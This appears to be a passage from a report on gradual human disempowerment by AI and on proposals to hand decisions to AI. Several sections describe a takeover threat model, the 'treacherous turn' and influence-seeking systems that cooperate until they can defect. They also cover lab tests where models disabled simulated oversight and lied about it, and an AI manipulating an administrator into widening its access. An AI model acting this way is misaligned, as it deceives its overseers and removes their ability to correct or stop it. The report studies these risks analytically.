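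Workers' share of national income depends on how many new tasks go to people. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), that share recovers from about 40% to about 60% as these tasks become more plentiful, though total output is somewhat lower. But even a high share wouldn't show that people were still making decisions, since a warehouse worker can be paid well to go wherever a voice in her headset sends her.

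### Will there be time to respond?

Davidson also thinks that much of the work on this problem can wait, because a gradual loss gives people time to study it as it happens, and they will have better AI to help them. This argument assumes that people will still be able to recognise and reverse bad decisions.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to evaluate and challenge AI decisions. Officials see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they bypass it in one crisis after another. The analysts who could have challenged an AI system's decisions leave or move to emergency work, until rebuilding their teams would cost more than any agency is willing to spend. Elections continue, but representatives approve recommendations they can't evaluate. In Sahoo's simulation, this takes 15 to 20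 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models how competition could erode expertise. In the model, people's unaided skill fades over time, and they renew it by working without AI. The model penalizes anyone who produces less than the average, so each person's use of AI pushes the others to use more. Suppose a lawyer's skill starts at 100 and fades by a tenth each year, while a full year of work without AI adds back 10. If she never uses AI, she stays at 100. If she gives AI 80% of her work, she adds back only 2 a year, and her skill falls to 67 after five years and 48 after ten.

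She may not notice, because her output stays high for as long as the AI works. Meng assumes that people judge the risk of AI failure by how often they have seen it fail. If they start with an estimate of 10% a year and lower it by a tenth of its value after each year without a failure, their estimate will be about 3.5% after ten such years. By then the true risk has grown, because fewer people can catch the AI's errors. When the AI does fail, firms under pressure to meet their targets repair the damage with more AI.

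Meng accepts that a fully rational person who understood the whole system wouldn't necessarily be reassured by years without incident. That people's skills fade is also an assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. The Norwegian doctors who used an AI detector in colonoscopies showed no loss of skill when they no longer had it.

Krook likens a society that has let AI take over its decisions to a person under conservatorship, whose guardian decides for them. To leave the conservatorship, that person has to show they can manage their own affairs, which is difficult without practice. Waiting to act is therefore reasonable for losses that people can see and reverse, such as falling wages that a government could offset by taxing AI, but much riskier for the loss of skills they would need to notice that something had gone wrong.

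## How does this differ from losing control of AI?

The officials and lawyers in these models lose control of decisions even though the AI does what they ask. Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI describes a different danger, in which a capable system pursues goals its makers never intended, deceives them, resists correction and eventually takes power. The two dangers can look alike for a long time, and one can lead to the other, but they require different safeguards.

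### The takeover scenario

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Whatever goal a system has, it will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and controls more resources. A highly capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to stop people from correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research by a large panel of experts, repeats one researcher's example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." While such a system is weak, its best strategy is to behave well, since its makers would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when it becomes strong enough to stop pretending.

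Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, examined the danger in 2022 for highly capable systems that plan and act on their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that the argument is conditional. If a system's objectives conflict with human interests, more control over its surroundings may help it achieve those objectives, but it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power.

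Recent versions are similar, and they don't require the AI to hate anyone. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe systems that appear to share their developers' aims during training but reveal different priorities once they are capable enough. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) starts from a scenario called *AI 2027* and considers a superintelligence that uses the planet's resources without regard for whether people exist.

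The next edition of the expert review, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists three conditions for such an outcome. A system must be able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and run where it has the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Because the instruction was extreme, these tests show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

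### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or stop it when it acts in unwanted ways. A takeover is an *active* loss of control, because the system's own behaviour undermines oversight. In a *passive* loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then stop supervising them. They may stop because the decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to check, or because they trust the systems and have no duty to check. The benefits reviewer who signs 252 cases without reading them is a small example.

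The *International AI Safety Report* said that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study", but then discussed mainly active ones. The 2026 edition restricts its section on loss of control to active scenarios and covers over-reliance partly in a separate section on human autonomy. That section describes autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. This requires authenticity (motives that are one's own), agency (the freedom and opportunity to act) and competence (the understanding and self-control that support both).

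The evidence in that section is mostly about individuals. In one experiment, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones if doing so took extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the possible effects on whole societies "highly speculative", which is fair, since nobody has measured them. But it also reports an argument that people whose judgement has weakened may be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors. A loss of autonomy could then make an active loss of control more likely.

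Later reviews differ in how much they cover passive loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts gradual changes in the economy, culture and government as a route to loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats the distinction between active and passive loss, but assesses only AI systems that seek power without their developers intending it.

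Under the 2025 report's definition, someone can keep full control of an AI system whose outputs determine her choices. The driver who follows every turn her route planner gives can still switch it off whenever she likes. Conversely, a program that copied itself across the internet could be beyond anyone's control without advising anyone. Computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without stopping the internet from working.

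Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, propose one definition that would cover both cases. They object that people who write about losing control often don't establish what control is. On their account, people are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so they can lose control without any AI gaining it. Control also exists at different levels. The driver has given up control over single turns but kept it over the trip, whereas someone who could no longer form her own goals would have lost it at the highest level. The drawback of this definition is that it is broad. Chin and colleagues accept that people could lose control in this sense long before advanced AI, so the definition needs some measure of severity to distinguish a catastrophe from an ordinary setback.

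### Earlier descriptions of the quieter outcome

In March 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano posted *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong. It describes two ways AI could go wrong. He thought a sudden coup by a powerful, malicious AI was probably not how it would happen.

In the first, humanity goes out "with a whimper". Machine learning works best on goals that are quick to measure. A system can learn by trial and error which messages make Bob vote for Alice, but it can't learn that way to help Bob work out whether he should, because no quick measurement shows whether it has succeeded. As institutions rely on such systems, the measured results stop matching what people wanted. Police forces create a sense of security by hiding their failures. Investors try to do something useful with their profits, and their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have. People get richer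 for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong.

In the second, humanity goes out "with a bang". Training may produce systems that seek influence, because such systems have good reason to score well in training. They make themselves useful until society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. During a war or a natural disaster, they stop cooperating. Christiano also imagined a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order that has no effect. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. Eventually people couldn't reverse the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that opposed reversing them.

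The whimper scenario is closer to this report's subject, because people in it still vote, invest and pass laws, but base those decisions on what AI systems show them. It is also broader than that subject, because it includes police forces and companies that act on people directly.

Lists of AI risks often include "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking that they used to do themselves. Grey and Segerie class it as a systemic risk, along with mass unemployment and the concentration of power, because it can happen without any single AI system behaving badly. Enfeeblement is a loss of ability, so it doesn't cover company directors who follow an AI's strategy only because they fear the share price would fall if they didn't.

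An essay in Fortune (2023) called the danger of AI "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", because AI can degrade people's abilities and change how they see themselves. Sharma and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people's judgements and actions are no longer their own, and people might become mere "substrates" through which AI lives. They call this outcome "the death of our humanity", a name they credit to Temple (2024). Everyone would still be alive, and perhaps comfortable. Of the four measures, depth would be at its greatest. The Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied rarely came close to this outcome.

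### Four outcomes compared

The table describes typical cases of each outcome. "Aligned" again means that an AI does what the people in charge of it want.

| | Takeover | Passive loss of control | Power concentrated in a few people | Choices determined by AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | AI systems | AI systems to which people have delegated | A few people, using AI | The people who receive the outputs |
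| Is intent needed? | The AI must pursue a conflicting goal, but needs no malice | No | Usually, on the part of those few | No |
| Who formally decides? | People, until the AI stops obeying | AI systems, or people who no longer check | The few in charge | The person making the choice |
| What would an observer see? | Helpful systems, then disobedience | Decisions that nobody reviews | Orders obeyed and most people ignored | Ordinary choices that match the advice |
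| Would aligned AI be enough? | Mostly | Probably not | No, and it might help the few | It depends on what the AI is aligned with |
| Can people reverse it? | Hardly, because the AI would resist | At first, but less easily once staff and skills are gone | Sometimes, while the few still need others | Often, unless it has changed their goals or skills |

The row on alignment matters most for policy. An army of aligned machines would obey its commander, which would prevent the machines from taking over but make it easier for the commander to do so. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems would not stop gradual disempowerment either, because competition would still displace people. They also distinguish power passing to a small group of humans from power passing to AI systems at the expense of humans generally.

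For individuals' choices, much depends on which of a person's wishes the AI serves. If a woman asks for help with love letters, an assistant that serves her immediate request will write them for as long as she asks, while one that serves her wish to speak for herself might first ask what she wants to say. Both assistants are aligned with her in some sense, and a developer has to choose between them.

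### Cases that fit more than one description

Suppose a health minister asks an AI system for three ways to shorten hospital waiting lists. She picks the second, and the system carries it out exactly as instructed. It would stop at once if she told it to, so by the usual tests she is in control. But the system also wrote the three options, the summary of the evidence, and most of the briefings from which she has learned about hospitals over the past two years.

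*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes Aguirre's term for the extreme version of this, "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control its human controllers. Whether that has happened to the minister depends on what she would have ordered after reading different briefings. If she would have protected emergency care whichever briefings she read, that part of the decision is still hers. If the system could as easily have led her to close emergency departments as to open them, its obedience gives her little protection, and an inspector who tested only whether it followed instructions would miss its influence over her.

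A hostile AI could also take over by giving advice. Christiano's influence-seeking systems start by making reasonable policy recommendations so that more people will consult them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more permissions. Suppose a network administrator accepts one recommendation to let the system manage its own access rights. The AI output has determined only one decision, so its breadth is close to zero, but that decision may be enough for the system to take over.

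An administrator might follow this adviser and a harmless one equally often, so investigators couldn't distinguish them by the follow rate. They would need to see what the recommendations had in common, for instance whether they kept widening the system's own access. Even then, investigators might not be able to tell which kind of adviser they had. Christiano saw no clean line between a system that pursues a badly chosen target and one that isn't pursuing the target at all.

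In the third case, a company tunes its assistant to favour the company's products or the laws it would like. The model is aligned with its owner, and its advice concentrates power by shifting users' choices in the owner's favour. Covert steering had little effect in the eight-week experiment on basic income, but that experiment didn't test advice about shopping or banking.

Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause, so an AI deliberately made to steer users in ways that harmed them would count as misuse, while one that acquired the same tendency by accident in training would be closer to misalignment. A user steered into buying the wrong pension would be equally badly off in either case. Grey and Segerie accept that their categories overlap, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into any one category.

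### Are the categories too vague to test?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found most of them poorly grounded. The papers tend to treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. They rarely mention the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI depends on, or the power of the companies that build it. Some assume without argument that AI will become conscious. Others give percentage probabilities for events that nobody knows how to estimate, which makes guesses look like measurements. The futures they describe can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. The reviewers worry that these scenarios distract governments from harm that AI is already doing.

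Much of this criticism is justified for the papers in the review, but the way they were selected limits how far it applies to other work. Bareis and colleagues searched two journal databases in September 2024 with terms such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI". Christiano's post was outside their scope because it isn't peer-reviewed. Kulveit and colleagues, who make company power and politics central to their account, published after the search, in January 2025. Papers on experiments that test how people use AI advice would seldom contain the search terms.

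Researchers who take loss of control seriously have also complained that the term is vague. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition. The 2025 International AI Safety Report counted only cases with no clear path back to control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI did not necessarily imply that the loss was irreversible. Stix and colleagues therefore rated 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy, and proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" is easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control can be contained at great cost, and a "strict" one is permanent, as with extinction.

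This is useful to emergency planners, but it leaves out a less visible outcome, human disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues excluded because it is so uncertain. Their proxy would probably have missed it anyway, since a country could grow richer every year while its people decided less and less.

Sienicki and Sienicki answer the charge of vagueness better, by dividing each scenario into steps and demanding separate evidence for each step. In their path to permanent disempowerment, people first transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful agency, and later lose the realistic means of restoring it. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next, and delegation alone proves little if people keep the right to decide and can replace the system. By this standard, the experiments on AI advice support only part of the early steps.

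The early steps toward AI outputs determining human decisions are easier to test than most claims about AI takeover, because experimenters can already measure how often people follow AI recommendations. It is much harder to test whether people would permanently lose the ability to decide for themselves. Researchers can check whether a bank still employs people who can judge a loan, but they can't observe in advance that a society will never recover that ability.

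### What each framing leads people to overlook

People who fear a takeover look for AI systems that misbehave, so developers test new models for deception, the ability to copy themselves and other skills that could undermine oversight. A model could pass every such test and still write most of a minister's briefings. Governments that adopt this framing have a similar blind spot. Stix and colleagues explain that California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. But if officials gradually stopped questioning an AI's advice over ten years, there might be no incident to report.

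The idea of passive loss of control focuses on decisions that institutions have delegated. It fits the benefits office well, but it can miss a man who asks an assistant every night whether to leave his wife, since no institution delegated that decision. People who worry about concentrated power ask who gives the orders, and may not notice that the leader giving them depends on advice he can't check.

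Looking only at whether AI outputs determine people's choices leaves out actions an AI takes on its own. An AI agent that empties a bank account or copies itself to another server without asking anyone has made no recommendation, so there is no follow rate to measure. This framing also leaves out how the decision affects the loan applicant. If the bank wrongly refuses her, she goes without the money whether the officer followed the AI's recommendation or made the mistake alone.

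## Should people hand decisions over to AI on purpose?

In most of the cases so far, people lose their say over decisions without meaning to. Some AI researchers and writers think people should deliberately give up certain decisions, and a few think people should eventually give up nearly all decisions. Deliberately transferring authority to AI systems is usually called a handover. People would have to decide whether to make the handover, and AI advice could determine that decision.

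### From driverless cars to government

The news site Axios summarised the case for handover in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. In some field, AI demonstrably makes better decisions than people do.
2. Refusing those decisions therefore costs lives or wealth.
3. Keeping the choice in human hands is not worth that cost.
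4. So it is irrational, or even wrong, to insist on human choice.

Supporters often point to driverless cars. Suppose human drivers in some country kill 40,000 people a year and driverless cars would kill 8,000. Banning driverless cars would then lead to 32,000 more deaths a year, and it is hard to think of anything about steering for oneself that would justify them. On Raz's account of authority, passengers would be right to defer to the car, because doing so helps them act on reasons they already have.

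In other activities, doing the thing oneself is much of the point. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes how a friend of Zhou's asked Claude to improve a programmed playthrough of the video game Pokémon Blue, which he had never run himself. A couple of days later he had a world record. This would delight somebody who wanted the record, but it would do very little to make them good at the game.

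Driving also suits the argument because the passenger still chooses where to go, and because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad. Crashes are easy to count, so researchers can compare human-driven and driverless cars over millions of miles. A city can withdraw permission for driverless cars after a month with too many crashes.

Government has few of these advantages. Suppose an AI in a finance ministry correctly forecasts that one budget would give every pensioner £20 more a week and another would pay for 50,000 nursery places. This forecast isn't enough to decide which budget is better, because voters disagree about how to weigh pensions against nursery places. The AI could be the best forecaster in the country and still be no better than anyone else at making that choice.

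A supporter of handover might answer that the AI could work out what voters would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. That would help wherever voters disagree only about the facts. If they would still disagree, the AI would need a rule for combining their wishes, such as following the majority or protecting the poorest. Choosing the rule is a political decision too, and being cleverer than the voters doesn't entitle the AI to make it.

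Even routine administration may improve less than AI's abilities suggest. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that if agencies keep their present incentives, AI may give them better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. For example, a transport agency that had already decided to close a railway line could have an AI write a persuasive 400-page assessment in an afternoon. Removing the officials, as a supporter of handover might propose, would move the incentive problem to the people who trained the AI, because they would decide what it was rewarded for. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even human-level AI does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

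### What the companies' leaders have said

In October 2026, Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will replace people as the driving force in society and take increasing control of companies and governments. He said people hold this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he despises this consensus.

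Ball argued that believers in this consensus have overestimated how fast AI will displace people. He said that if they had been told five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, they would have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. But employment is a weak measure of displacement, because people can keep their jobs and still follow AI advice in all their work. Ball accepted that he might be wrong, and that people might have to abandon many basic tenets of liberalism if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people.

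OpenAI published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views are Ball's own. He wrote in an earlier essay for the company's blog, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), that people should keep their autonomy in using AI even if that means giving up some security and economic growth. That position contradicts the claim that human choice is never worth what people give up for it.

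A week after *The Silent Consensus* appeared, Mills wrote in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, which far surpass human intelligence. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company, so readers can't tell how common the view is there. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

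Amodei's own public remarks concern particular fields. In a February interview, he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In another interview that month, he argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In an essay that year, he suggested as one possibility that AI systems could distribute the economy's resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

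Axios also cited an Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it received full corporate approval or was Amodei's own statement.

Amodei replied the day the article appeared. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He compared handing control to AI with autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He opposes the first and thinks the second is often desirable, though he would slow or stop some automation, for instance if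 it threatened severe job losses. Axios stood by its report.

His distinction between performing tasks and governing is sensible, but some work falls between the two. An AI that works out each household's tax bill under existing law is performing a task, and one that sets the tax rates is governing. An AI that chooses which households to investigate is doing something in between, because it leaves the law unchanged but decides whom the law is enforced against. A government could hand over a long series of such tasks, each sensible by itself, without ever debating whether to hand over government.

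Rival executives had already taken the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. At a conference in November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said people must stay in control. Neither named Anthropic, and Castro observes that their stated position is close to Amodei's.

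All three companies had money at stake. Anthropic had begun selling shares to the public only the week before, and on the day Amodei replied, the share price dipped below its first-day level (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Some AI leaders privately worry that talk of giving up decisions feeds a public backlash against the industry, so Amodei had a reason to deny the report whatever he believes. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic and would gain if customers came to see it as the company that wants machines in charge. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. He has a point, though Anthropic also sells systems that automate more and more work.

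Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines AI handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Amodei has denied holding this view, but Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports it, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz disagrees and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

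Mowshowitz has the better case on the remarks that Axios collected. Letting AI drive cars and run laboratories is far less than giving it ultimate control over humanity, and what Amodei's colleagues say is better evidence of their views than of his. The essay on AI systems distributing resources gives Williams more support, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but Amodei offered the idea as a possibility, not a plan.

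### Trusting a godlike AI

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended several ways of handing decisions over to AI. In the most complete, which he titled "God", people build a godlike AI and become confident that it is fully aligned. He would then rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's than give it detailed orders, and suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The reasoning seems to be that if an AI is far wiser than people and wants what is good for them, their instructions can only hinder it.

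Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes this passage and asks how people could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. Suppose that half of 1,000 godlike AIs that developers might build would be aligned, and that all of the aligned ones and 5% of the misaligned ones would pass the developers' tests. Then 500 aligned and 25 misaligned systems would pass, so one in 21 of those that passed would be misaligned. If a driverless taxi had a fault, crashes would reveal it and the company could repair it, but a misaligned AI that already ran the world might prevent anyone from repairing it.

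More testing would reduce this risk, but during the delay people would die of diseases that the AI could have cured. Suppose another year of tests would lower the risk of a failed handover by two percentage points. Waiting would be worth it if failure would do more harm than fifty years of a successful handover would do good. Extinction or permanent tyranny would easily do that much harm. People could also have many of the benefits without a handover, since an AI can design a cancer drug without choosing the health budget.

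Teslo has other objections that apply even if the AI is benevolent. In the future she describes, people live comfortably but no longer choose where their civilisation is going, and she sees no satisfying account of how they would remain useful to one another. She also finds that supporters seldom explain what a handover would look like in practice. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the most prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account.

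Many people who expect a handover don't welcome it. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that he didn't prefer rule by an AI, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrives, and that it was better than everyone dying. Every alternative Mowshowitz knows of seems to him either worse than handover or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most companies know that handover is a bad solution but have no better one.

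Mowshowitz considers a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to have AI systems monitor and control other AI systems, so that aligned ones stay ahead of misaligned ones. He admires the proposal, but it needs a limit on the speed of AI progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

This is a fair challenge to Altman and Wang, because saying that people should stay in control does not explain how they could control something far more capable than themselves. But a lack of good alternatives would not make handover safe. It would also be a reason to delay superintelligence, which Mowshowitz treats as the exception, although competition makes delay difficult. The challenge does not apply to the AI systems that already advise judges and loan officers, since institutions can restrict those or stop using them.

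### Who could agree on everyone's behalf?

A passenger who lets a car drive her consents only for herself, but handing government over to AI would also bind people who had refused it. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the project of replacing people with AI, and that nobody would if they had the chance. As an objection to building AI at all, this is too broad, because inventors don't normally need a vote and parliaments can regulate what they invent. It is much stronger against a system that would hold authority over people who never chose to use it.

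Even a referendum might not make a permanent handover to AI legitimate. Suppose a country approved one by 60% to 40%. People who lose an ordinary election usually accept the result partly because they can win the next one, but after a permanent handover there might be no later election that mattered. Today's children and everyone born later would have had no vote. Foreigners wouldn't have had one either, though a superintelligent AI would surely affect them. Even the entire American electorate is only about 3% of the world's population.

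In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes making direct democracy practical by giving each citizen an AI agent as a political delegate. If each person could instruct and dismiss her own delegate, nobody would have to consent for anyone else, and people could still want different things. But if most delegates ran on the same few models, a bias in those models could move millions of votes in one direction at once.

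Connor Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the general public. The polls that Castro cites measure attitudes to data centres rather than to handover. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and 77% worried that data centres would raise the cost of electricity. Someone can oppose a data centre because of her electricity bill without having a view on who should govern. Support for handover seems far more common among specialists. Williams reports that Teslo puts it at 30 to 40% of the AI safety community, and higher inside the AI companies, but this is one observer's estimate, not a survey result.

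### Could people take authority back?

A right to revoke the handover would meet some of these objections. The law might, for example, end the AI's authority unless voters renewed it every ten years. But Ball, borrowing a phrase from James Madison, warns against trusting written limits, or "parchment barriers", to restrain power. If the state no longer needed people's work or taxes, citizens who voted to end the AI's authority could not enforce the result if the AI ignored it.

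They would also need people who still had the skills to take over. A country that had replaced its tax office with an AI twenty years earlier could vote to stop using the AI, but it would struggle to collect taxes while it trained new staff. A city could ban driverless cars overnight only if enough of its residents still knew how to drive.

Voters would also need to be able to judge whether the AI was governing well. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might then keep an AI in power because they could not tell whether they would be better off without it.

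Supporters face an unavoidable trade-off in deciding whether voters can reverse the handover. If an AI reliably gives up its authority whenever voters ask, it is more like a very able civil service than the AI in Alexander's "God". If it may overrule them for their own good, their consent at the handover has to cover everything it does afterwards, including things nobody foresaw.

### When AI advice produces the consent

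Before voting to hand decisions over to AI, people would probably discuss it with AI assistants. Their consent could still be valid, since an assistant might give them sound arguments they had not considered. But the assistants, or the companies behind them, might be the ones gaining the authority. Courts are suspicious of a similar conflict of interest when the person who drafted a will inherits under it, even if the deceased signed it freely.

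Conversations with chatbots could change the result of a vote on a handover. In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot raised or lowered support for a monthly payment by 21 percentage points. As an illustration, suppose 45% of voters favoured a handover, and a third of the electorate had a conversation that raised support among them by 21 points. Overall support would rise by 7 points, to 52%. This isn't a forecast, because a real campaign would have opponents, and the effect might fade before the vote or be smaller on a question people cared about more.

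Whether the choice was the voters' own depends, as with the loan officer, on whether they would have voted the other way if the same assistants had recommended it, whatever they valued or knew. If they would have, any authority the referendum gave the handover came from the AI itself. Asking voters whether they felt free would not settle whether the choice was theirs.

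## Could AI outputs ever determine all human decisions?

AI outputs will almost certainly never determine literally all human decisions, because they would have to settle every choice anyone makes, from what to wear to whether to vote for handing government to AI. But people could still make minor personal choices while nothing they chose affected how their country was run, who got work or what their children learned. That outcome would be nearly as bad, and it would require much less of AI.

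### What "wholly" would mean

On breadth, "wholly" means every decision by every person, including people who never use a computer, so even one person who decided without AI would be an exception. On strength, it means that once people had the output, nothing they valued, knew or reasoned could change what they did. In Oberman's model, this is the limit ε = 1, which reliance can approach but never reach. On permanence, it means that nobody could ever reverse the arrangement.

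Depth is more complicated. The loan officer absorbed an AI system's idea of a good borrower, but her decisions are wholly determined only if the system would have given her those standards no matter what she was like at the start. In terms of the function, her present H would have to depend on past values of A and not at all on her initial H. If her father's horror of debt still makes her slightly stricter than her colleagues, her decisions are partly her own.

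The lesser state could arise even if AI outputs determined far fewer decisions. Suppose the people of a town freely make 60% of their decisions, about meals, clothes, films and small talk, while AI outputs determine the other 40%, about jobs, loans, schools and votes. Although they make most of their decisions themselves, they have less say over their lives than people who let an AI pick every meal and film but make up their own minds about work and politics.

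### How many decisions would be left?

Suppose 90% of decisions have some AI input, and the output determines 90% of those. Both figures are invented, and the second is higher than the follow rates in the puzzle experiments. AI outputs then directly fix

0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

or 81% of all decisions. The other 19% consist of 10% with no AI input and 9% in which people got advice and went their own way. If half of that 19% rest on beliefs that people formed through AI, another 9.5% belong in the total, which comes to 90.5%.

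The last step overcounts, because a belief formed through AI can influence a decision without determining it, as in the vote on rent control. A stricter count would include only beliefs so firm that nothing else the person knew could have changed the decision, and it would probably come to far less than half.

The table shows what happens to the total when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Fixed directly | Fixed through beliefs | Total |
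|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 81% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| AI has input into every decision | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| People follow every output they get | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Both 90% figures rise to 99% | 98% | 1% | 99% |
| Both rise to 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AI formed the beliefs behind all the other decisions | 81% | 19% | 100% |

The share of human decisions determined by AI outputs can reach 100% in two ways. Either AI advises on every decision and people always follow it, or every decision they make without AI or against its advice follows from beliefs that AI gave them. At 99%, someone who makes a hundred decisions a day would still make one that AI didn't determine.

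Even if AI outputs determined ninety-nine of a person's hundred decisions, the remaining one could matter more than the rest if it were the choice of which AI to use. Suppose a woman makes 1,000 decisions a year. Her assistant's outputs directly determine 810 of them, but she freely chooses which assistant to use. If a rival assistant would advise her differently on a fifth of those 810, switching would change 162 decisions. How much this helps her depends on what she knows about the two assistants. If she chooses the one with the nicer voice, the 162 changed decisions may be no closer to what she wants. If she asks her current assistant which one to use, its answer may determine that choice too.

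Sienicki and Sienicki define meaningful agency as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This doesn't require people to supervise everything AI does. A society could let AI outputs determine 95% of its decisions and still meet that standard if the remaining 5% were the ones that preserve this ability.

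### What might keep some decisions free

People react differently to the same advice, and they also forget things, misread screens and press the wrong button. These mistakes do little to prevent AI outputs from determining decisions. The definition of determination already allows for chance, and a nurse who gives the wrong dose because she misread the recommendation has not used her own judgement. More capable AI would also catch more of these mistakes.

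Differences between people are a more serious obstacle, because no single output will influence everyone the same way. But a capable system can tailor its output to each person, as the hypothetical lending algorithm did when it lowered scores for a lenient manager. The more widely people used such a system, the more it could learn about how each of them reacts.

AI outputs won't determine all human decisions as long as some people refuse to use AI, and some will. The Amish, whose congregations decide for themselves which technologies to accept, number about 400,000 in North America and are growing quickly. But refusing gets harder as AI spreads. If the bank, the clinic and the school all expect to deal with a parent's AI assistant, a parent without one will spend hours on the phone. More capable AI would also make it harder to earn a living without it. The Amish can live as they do partly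 because the majority allows it. For example, they can take their children out of school after the eighth grade because the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1972.

People need no advice on many choices about their bodies, such as when to shift in a chair, scratch or stop eating. Better AI would not make them want advice on these, but wider use of AI might, since watches can already prompt their owners to stand up. Most of these are minor choices, though, which people would still make themselves in the lesser state. People have always sought advice on the important bodily and intimate choices, such as whether to have a child or leave a husband, and some now seek it from chatbots.

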